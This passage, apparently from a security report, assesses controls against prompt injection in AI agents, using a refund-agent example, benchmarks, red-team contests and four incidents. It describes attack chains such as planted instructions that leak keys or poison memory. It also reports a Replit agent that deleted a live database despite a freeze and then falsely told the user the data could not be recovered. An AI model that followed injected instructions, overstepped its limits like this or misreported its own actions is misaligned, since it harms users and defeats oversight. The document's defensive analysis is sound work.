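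To apply the rule, the shop can label each of the refund agent's tools:

| Tool | Untrusted input | Sensitive data or systems | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer emails | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Look up orders | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Issue refunds | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Send replies | | | ✓ |

The agent has all three properties. Customer emails are both untrusted and sensitive, because anyone can send one and genuine customers include their addresses. Security researcher Michael Bargury, in notes on *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), calls this overlap the big problem with Meta's own example of an email assistant, whose inbox receives both spam and private messages. The order database also contains untrusted text if it stores delivery notes that customers typed.

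### Risks that arise from combinations

Labelling tools this way can reveal dangers that a threat-by-threat review misses. For example, an assistant that reads salary records and answers managers' questions inside a company has private data, but no untrusted input and no contact with the outside. Adding a tool for looking up web pages introduces both missing properties, because the pages are untrusted and the requests for them can carry salaries out in the web address. A reviewer with a threat list might still approve the tool because it is read-only and can't run code.

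*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but allowed ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds, without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. When the computer looked up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker. Reading a file and checking a connection are both routine, so a reviewer who assessed them separately could easily approve both.

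Threat lists can include combinations of tools, but the reviewer still has to think of the particular chain. OWASP covers chained tools under privilege compromise, and OpenAI lists approved capabilities that combine into an unintended business effect. Four tools make six pairs and ten make 45, before counting longer chains. With the Rule of Two, the reviewer only has to label each new tool and check whether it gives the agent all three properties. Meta suggests that tools could declare their labels in software, so that a system could automatically block an action or ask for approval.

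### Bringing the refund agent into line

The shop could remove the untrusted input. Meta's email assistant does this by reading only messages from trusted senders, but the shop has to accept complaints from any customer, and anyone can become a customer by buying something cheap. The shop could instead replace email with a form that asks for an order number and a reason from a menu. The form would have no free text, so if the shop also hid the delivery notes from the agent, an attacker would have nowhere to put an instruction. But customers with unusual problems would have to contact staff, and the shop would hardly need a language model to process such a simple form.

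Without access to sensitive data and systems, the agent could only answer questions about delivery times and the returns policy, and staff would have to handle every refund. A smaller step is to limit the agent to the verified sender's emails and orders, which largely deals with the trifecta. But the agent would still break the Rule of Two, because the payment service is a sensitive system.

The shop could instead have an employee approve everything the agent does. Besides the 20 minutes a day for refunds, the employee would have to check replies, which are outside communication too. If the shop gets 60 emails a day and checking each reply takes a minute, that adds an hour a day.

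Approval may also catch less than the shop expects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. In each session, researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic used the study to argue for an automated check. The shop's employee might do better than the testers because a refund is easier to understand than a command, but the decline is still a good reason to ask for few approvals.

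Software can do some of the checking. The payment service already checks refunds, and the shop can also limit replies to fixed templates sent to the customer's verified address. These checks control where money and information go, but they can't verify whether the lamp was broken. The shop might reasonably rely on them for small refunds and require approval above $100. This arrangement probably doesn't satisfy the Rule of Two, so the shop should record it as an accepted risk.

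### How much damage before someone has to decide

The Rule of Two gives the same answer for an agent that pays $20 refunds and one that pays salaries. OpenAI's enterprise guidance has three measures that distinguish them, which it recommends using alongside threat modelling:

| Measure | Definition | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | What the agent can read or use, what it can do there, and where it can send things | Emails, order records, refunds to customers' cards and replies |
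| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after the controls are enforced | $1,000 in any 24 hours, plus a leak of any order the agent can look up |
| Maximum completed effect | The worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required | No fixed amount |

The $1,000 limit doesn't set a maximum completed effect, because it renews automatically each day. If nobody noticed an attack for 30 days, the shop could lose $30,000. The evening review doesn't set a maximum either, because the agent keeps paying even if the employee forgets the review.

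The shop could set a real maximum by having the payment service stop issuing refunds after a total of $1,000 until an employee checks the list and releases another $1,000. This would be safer than a daily limit that renews itself. With genuine refunds of about $350 a day, the employee would check the list roughly every three days. Each check would cover about 28 ordinary refunds of $35, which is much less work than approving them one by one.

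OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It warns that approving outgoing messages is not enough if the agent can read sensitive records, because it could disclose them through another permitted route. The shop therefore needs to restrict order lookups even if an employee reads every reply.

### Designs that contain untrusted text

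An agent can also read untrusted text without letting that text control what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. It describes six ways to build such agents, three of which would suit parts of the shop's work.

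In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service chatbot might send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. An injected message can still make the model choose the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe no matter who sent the message. The shop could use this pattern for routine questions, but "refund this order" would not be safe enough to include. The chatbot would also turn away reasonable requests its developers hadn't thought of.

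With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a series of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email. The refund agent's job starts with an untrusted email, so the shop would have to fix one plan for all emails: look up the sender's order, decide on a refund and reply. A hidden instruction couldn't add a search of other customers' orders, but it could still influence the refund decision and the amount.

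In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the email, and a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing it. The quarantined model might return only an order number and one of five reasons for the complaint, and ordinary software would reject anything else. For longer text, the privileged model can use a placeholder, such as "customer's message", which the software replaces with the real text only when it makes the tool call.

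The email then can't give the privileged model new instructions, but it can still make the quarantined model report that an intact lamp arrived broken. If the quarantined model also drafts the reply, an attacker can control the wording. The shop would also lose some flexibility, because the privileged model can't use details that don't fit the format.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular jobs. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

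### What the short rules leave out

The Rule of Two limits an agent's capabilities, but it is designed around prompt injection. Meta says that following it does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege instead of replacing it. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent reads only trusted sources but can change some of a company's live systems without human approval. This agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake. A limit on the maximum effect an agent can complete would help here, because it applies whatever caused the deletion.

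The coding agent's safety also depends on its sources being trustworthy. Meta suggests filtering them by author. Bargury thinks this would be very difficult because most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them. An update can also make a trusted tool malicious, giving the agent a third property without anyone noticing. OpenAI recommends keeping newly added actions switched off until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

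An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering more than data theft, but objected that Meta's diagram put the label "safe" on the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" include any system that matters for security, so an agent without access to them could change things only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

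Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent, but developers then have to decide which systems matter. The shop might not think of its social media page as sensitive, since everything on it is public. But a malicious comment there could lead the agent that answers comments to announce a false product recall.

Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Bargury asks whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory. In one session, the refund agent could read an attacker's email, without access to orders or payments, and save a note that a certain customer's refunds need no checks. A later session that reads no emails but can look up orders and pay refunds could then load the note. Neither session appears to have all three properties, yet the attacker's instruction would have reached the payment tool.

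This has happened with ChatGPT's Mac app, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory that made it send all the user's later conversations to an attacker. The shop should therefore treat any notes the agent saved after reading a stranger's text as untrusted, as it would when tracing taint.

Better models may eventually make the Rule of Two unnecessary. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites a test in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the most resistant model from another company. But even 2.0% is high for an agent that pays out money, because an attacker can keep sending emails at almost no cost.

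Anthropic later reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with Claude Code's automated check switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package with instructions for a coding agent to download "model files" before running the package's tests. The program the agent is told to use for the download steals data. The request looks like ordinary setup, so he doubts an automated check could stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage even if the agent installed the package.

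## Experiments on whether the usual controls stop attacks

Baselines usually contain two kinds of protection against prompt injection. Detectors, warnings and special training are meant to stop the model from obeying hostile text. Permission limits and sandboxes work outside the model and restrict what the agent can do if it obeys anyway. In experiments, detectors and training work well against known attacks but much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Permission limits and sandboxes look stronger, but they make the agent somewhat less useful, and fewer people seem to have tried to break them.

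### AgentDojo

In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues simulated an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill, and paired them with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. Software checks the accounts and inboxes afterwards to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted.

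They tried four defences on an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% or 58% | 50% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 42% | 56% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 28% | 67% |
| Injection detector | 8% | 21% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56% |

The first row has two success rates because the paper's own tables disagree.

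The detector and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent with the detector finished far fewer tasks. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the detector halts the agent when it finds an injection, leaving the user's task unfinished. But the detector also raised many false alarms. At the shop, an employee would have to handle each honest complaint that the detector flagged by mistake.

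With the tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails loses the tool for sending them, so a malicious email can't make it send one. The filter doesn't help if the attack needs the same tools as the user's task, as it did in 17% of the test cases. The refund agent has the same problem, because it needs the refund tool for its ordinary job. The shop therefore needs limits on how the agent uses each tool as well as on which tools it has.

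These were simple, fixed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that repeating the user's request would probably not withstand an attacker who knew about it.

### Attackers who adapt

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested this concern in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

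CAISI tested a model without added defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden answers). They used automated attacks adapted to each defence and a contest with more than 500 people. Attackers' success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

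The results for defences against prompt injection include these:

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
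| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Three of the four defences in the 2024 study have close counterparts in this table, including a detector from the same company, Protect AI. The fourth, the tool filter, has no counterpart and was the only one that took abilities away from the agent.

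Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of scenarios, where the search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These figures apply to a determined, well-informed attacker. The automated attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the shop would not see. The researchers also used different tests for different defences, so the table doesn't show that PIGuard is better than MELON. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

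A baseline can therefore reasonably include a detector, but a detector doesn't justify omitting a permission limit. Singapore's ARC framework makes that mistake more likely by ranking injection filters above minimum permissions.

### Contests and system cards in 2026

Public contests are a good way to find attacks that a developer's own tests miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, made the agent break its rules.

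*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused a particular harmful action and also left no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

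Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model is therefore a control with a measured effect, although few baselines treat it as a main control. The rates are averages over scenarios of very different difficulty. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted and never in the other 24.

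Keeping the choice of model secret would not protect the shop much. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on weak models, by contrast, seldom worked on robust ones.

The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. However, they had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to the agent and try again within the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as better-trained models.

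The organiser, Gray Swan, turns attacks from its contests into a fixed test. AI companies now include this test in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds is 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives 1.0% on a similar set of attacks. The two companies used different safeguards in the test, so their results are only roughly comparable.

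Anthropic also reports a harder test on 40 coding scenarios. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model, with thinking on | Fixed attacks: chance of a success in 15 attempts | Trained attacker: coding scenarios broken | The same, with probes |
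|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looks safer than Opus 5 in the first test and less safe in the second. The fixed test also covers tool use and operating a computer, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Fable 5.1's attack success rate was only 0.3% on fixed coding attacks alone. A trained attacker still broke most of the coding scenarios, which a buyer who saw only the 0.3% figure would not expect.

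The probes, which are detectors, clearly helped. For Fable 5.1, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, a drop of 78%. They cut the number of broken scenarios by only 42%, which is the more relevant figure when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Most of these tests examine a model with some of its safeguards, not the complete product a customer uses, but that is starting to change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty, also run by Gray Swan, for injection attacks on agent harnesses that companies have deployed.

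### Limits outside the model

Two research systems show what happens when ordinary software decides which actions an agent may take.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against written rules before it goes through. A rule can refer to the tool and to the values the model has filled in. For the refund agent, a rule could allow only refunds of $200 or less on orders that belong to the verified sender.

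The first version of the paper reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, and a later version reported 0%. The agents remained about as useful as before. This is a much better tradeoff than with AgentDojo's detector, which cut the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half.

The researchers, however, wrote their rules for a benchmark whose tasks they could read in advance. That is realistic for an agent that only handles refunds, but less so for a general assistant that may get any request. The researchers also had a language model write rules, which saves work but brings back some dependence on a model's judgement. An organisation that tries this should have the model write the rules before it reads any untrusted content.

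CaMeL, from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further and separates the plan from the data. It builds on the dual LLM pattern and works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, with no tools, extracts facts such as a date or an address from untrusted text.
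3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against a security policy.

The third step adds protection that a fixed plan alone lacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested in an email. An attacker who controls the email might change the address. CaMeL can block the document from being sent because the new address belongs to someone without permission to read it. In the shop, a policy could block any refund whose amount came from the customer's email rather than the order database.

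CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks fail because the agent can't plan them without first reading untrusted data, such as when a user asks it to "do what the email says".

Neither system was among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Adaptive attackers should gain less against them, because rewording an attack doesn't get a forbidden call past a fixed rule. An attacker can still look for harmful actions that the rules permit, such as a refund for a lamp that never broke. The protection therefore depends on how well the policy is written, and an experiment with well-written policies doesn't show how well a busy shop would write its own.

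### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Most baselines recommend human approval for risky actions. Anthropic's study of paid testers is the most direct evidence on whether people notice danger, and the testers rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic had also reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. It does show that most prompts don't change what happens, which is a good reason to have fewer of them. Testing whether users catch dangerous requests requires planting some, as in the tester study.

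Sandboxing can reduce permission prompts, because the agent asks only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use.

This figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. Fewer prompts may well lead to more careful answers, but no experiment seems to have combined a sandbox with planted commands. The eight remaining prompts are also likely to be the riskiest, since they concern actions outside the sandbox.

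OpenAI measured whether the agent asks for approval at all, which is an earlier step. It gave models office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. In some runs, the models had a confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
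|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by the older model. It had little overall effect on the newer model, which already caused fewer problems, and didn't reduce that model's rate of data leaks at all. An agent may not recognise that it is about to disclose something, and then it has no reason to ask.

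The confirmation policy is also just text in the prompt, so it is weaker than a payment service that blocks any refund above $100 until an employee approves it. OpenAI's test doesn't cover that kind of control, or how carefully a person would read the request.

### Why one success rate cannot rank controls

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

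| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If the shop adds a filter that halves the success rate from 1% to 0.5% per email, the attacker can get back to a 63% chance of success by sending 200 emails instead of 100, and the extra hundred cost almost nothing. The shop's $1,000 limit holds however many emails arrive. The filter is still useful because it makes an attack slower and easier to notice, but its percentage can't be compared directly with a dollar limit on losses.

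Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and their average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks evidently fail nearly every time, however often they are repeated. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

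The attack success rate reported for a model also depends on the type of task, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are in place. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

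The same model can get different results when a test is revised but keeps its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, a figure Schneier also cited. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added and some test conditions changed. Both figures are correct, but a supplier that quotes the first would look better than a competitor tested on the newer set.

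An attack success rate also depends on which attempts researchers count. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants could try an attack and see the response before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks.

An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and it warns that an attack that rarely succeeds can do more harm than one that often does. For the refund agent, a control could have a good average but little value if it stopped 95% of attempts to get a rude reply and none of the attempts to get a refund.

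A fair comparison would test each control on the same agent, against attackers who know about the control and have the same number of attempts. It would report the largest loss and the ordinary tasks that the agent could no longer do. AgentDojo comes close to this for four defences, but it does not include attackers who adapt to the defence. No similar comparison seems to exist for a whole baseline.

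### Common controls without a test

Some of the most widely recommended controls appear in none of these experiments, and there seems to be no controlled test of them on AI agents:

| Control | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | How quickly investigators trace a harmful action to the right agent |
| Credentials that expire after each job | How much a hijacked agent can still reach, compared with one that has standing access |
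| Tamper-evident logs | Whether staff notice that someone has altered a record |
| Regular review of logs | How many planted false refunds reviewers find, and after how many days |
| An approved list of tools | How often developers connect an agent to a malicious tool, with and without the list |
| A way to stop the agent | How much damage occurs between the first alarm and the shutdown |
| A named owner for each risk | Whether teams with an owner fix known weaknesses sooner |

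Most of these controls are meant to limit or reveal damage after an attack has succeeded, so a benchmark that counts successful injections would not measure their benefit. A test of these controls would have to continue after the injection and include the staff who respond to it, which takes longer and costs more than running a model through 629 cases.

The lack of a test matters more for some controls than for others. An expiring credential stops working when it expires, but how much an attacker can do before then is an open question. Log review is less certain to work, because it depends on tired people noticing something unusual in a long list. The shop could test this by adding ten false refunds to the evening list over a month and counting how many the employee finds.

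## Four incidents checked against the baselines

Incidents involve complete products, working credentials and the staff who have to respond, so they offer some evidence about controls that nobody has tested in an experiment. To check a baseline against an incident, one breaks the incident into steps, names a control that would have stopped each step, and looks up whether the published baselines require it.

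People close to four incidents since 2025 have described them in detail. A Replit coding agent deleted live data, which the user later recovered. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it has no known victims. Criminals spread malware through ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, and nobody has published a count of the victims. An intruder released a tampered version of the coding tool Cline, but it did little harm.

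In the tables below, the status column gives examples from the sets, not a full comparison.

### Replit: test work on a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

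Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no data. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The agent's explanation that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025) is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text.

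| Step | Control that would have broken it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The test and live versions of the app shared one database | Separate test and live systems | NIST: high baseline only |
| The agent could delete live records | Least privilege | NIST: moderate and high baselines; ARC: Level 1 |
| The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent | Approval of irreversible actions, enforced by software | ARC: Level 0 in one version, Level 1 in another; AIUC-1: supplemental |
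| The agent gave false information about recovery | Backups that staff have tested themselves | NIST: backups in all three baselines, tests in moderate and high |

Aguardic notes that AIUC-1 also requires limits on the data an agent can access. But SaaStr could not have separated the databases on its own, because Replit ran them. SaaStr writes that it never imagined the two versions would share a database.

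The loss was limited. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration containing real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Within days, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones and to restrict the agent to the development copy by default. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation and started work on a planning-only mode. SaaStr points out that this mode still doesn't enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest change because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction.

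A backup is little use if the agent can delete it too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar failure at a rental software company, which had a 30-hour outage. The summary is AI-generated, so its details need checking, but it suggests that a baseline should require backups that the agent cannot access.

### EchoLeak: three controls that Copilot already had

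Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that a stranger could make Copilot leak some of this material by sending the employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information and matches its steps to NIST controls.

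| Step | Control | Did Copilot have it? | Status in NIST's baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text | Input filter (SI-10) | Yes, but it missed this wording | Moderate and high |
| Copilot used the stranger's email and internal files in the same answer | Least privilege (AC-6) | Only as an optional setting | Moderate and high |
| The answer contained a link that carried private data | Control of information flows (AC-4) | Yes, but it missed one format of link | Moderate and high |
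| The employee's software contacted the link automatically | Limits on outside connections (SC-7) | Yes, but a permitted Microsoft service could relay the request | All three |

An assessor could have marked three of these four controls as in place, yet the attack got past all three. Only a test in which someone tried to get past them would have revealed the gaps. A Statement of Applicability would not have revealed them, because Microsoft hadn't left those controls out.

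Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack fails if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Willison (2025) likewise treats EchoLeak as a case of the lethal trifecta. The argument is convincing, but it lacks clear experimental support. Reddy and Gujral include a table of which defences would stop which steps and refer at one point to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

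Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Copilot now reportedly strips the relevant kinds of link and image from outside content. Organisations can also set Copilot to ignore external email, which removes the dangerous combination but prevents it from summarising a customer's message.

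### ClawHub: add-ons that nobody had vetted

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the marketplace for its "skills", add-ons that give the assistant new abilities. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to one campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Some of the newer malicious skills posed as security scanners.

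Most of the skills in the campaign looked useful but listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. That program stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and files.

| Step | Control that would have broken it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals published skills from new accounts | Checks on publishers | A job for the marketplace, which an operator's baseline does not bind |
| Users added skills that looked genuine | An approved list of tools and versions | Five Eyes: recommended; Australia: selecting suitable tools is a "should" |
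| The skill called for a second program | A block on unapproved software | NIST: moderate and high baselines |
| The program collected passwords and sent them out | Isolation from personal files, and limits on outside connections | NIST: connection limits in all three baselines |

VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills, and that the 1,184 malicious ones came from 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. A simple limit on uploads per new account would have slowed the spread of these skills.

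Narrowing the assistant's permissions would have helped less than it appears. If the user pasted in the installation command themselves, the program ran with the user's access rather than the assistant's. Running the assistant on a separate machine would have protected the user's files only if the user had installed the program on that machine.

In response, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service that also uses a language model to summarise what the code does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. ClawHub repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw warned from the start that scanning would miss some harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

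The warning was justified. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two used the same false-prerequisite trick as the original campaign, and a third evaded the scanners with an oversized file. A fourth directed users who asked financial questions to links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth pooled cryptocurrency from many people's agents to help its operator profit from launching a new token. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and announced further screening with NVIDIA in June.

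### Cline: from a GitHub issue to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a second agent, which ran on Claude and sorted the issues (problem reports) that people posted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that text in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's code.

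The sorting agent had limited permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An intruder could plant files there and, once the publishing job loaded them, steal its credentials. The intruder could also use those credentials to publish the main product.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline, but the company did not fix it. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish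 a tampered package.

| Step | Control that would have broken it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that read strangers' text could run commands | Least privilege | NIST: moderate and high baselines; ARC: Level 1 |
| The agent shared storage with the publishing job | Isolation of the publishing job | Five Eyes: recommended between agents, but this job was not an agent |
| Credentials for test versions could publish the main product | Narrow access tokens | ARC: Level 0 |
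| Nobody acted on Khan's report | A monitored channel for reports | NIST: a public channel in all three baselines |
| The exposed token still worked | Credentials that expire after each job | Five Eyes: recommended |

Cline had a channel for reports, so the fourth control was present but did not work. Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the stolen token let the intruder publish without it.

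The package was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent, but Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. The intruder could have installed something much more harmful. Khan called the sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it, so the first step in the table is a likely reconstruction.

Cline has since stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, and its staff must test that a cancelled credential no longer works. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Cline also promised a formal process for handling security reports, with deadlines.

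### Would separation have done more than better detection?

The answer is probably yes in three of the four cases. No filter for hostile text could have saved Lemkin's database, because no attacker was involved. A better filter could have caught the particular email that Aim Labs wrote, but somebody could have reworded the email to get past it. Keeping external email away from internal files would have stopped the attack however the email was worded.

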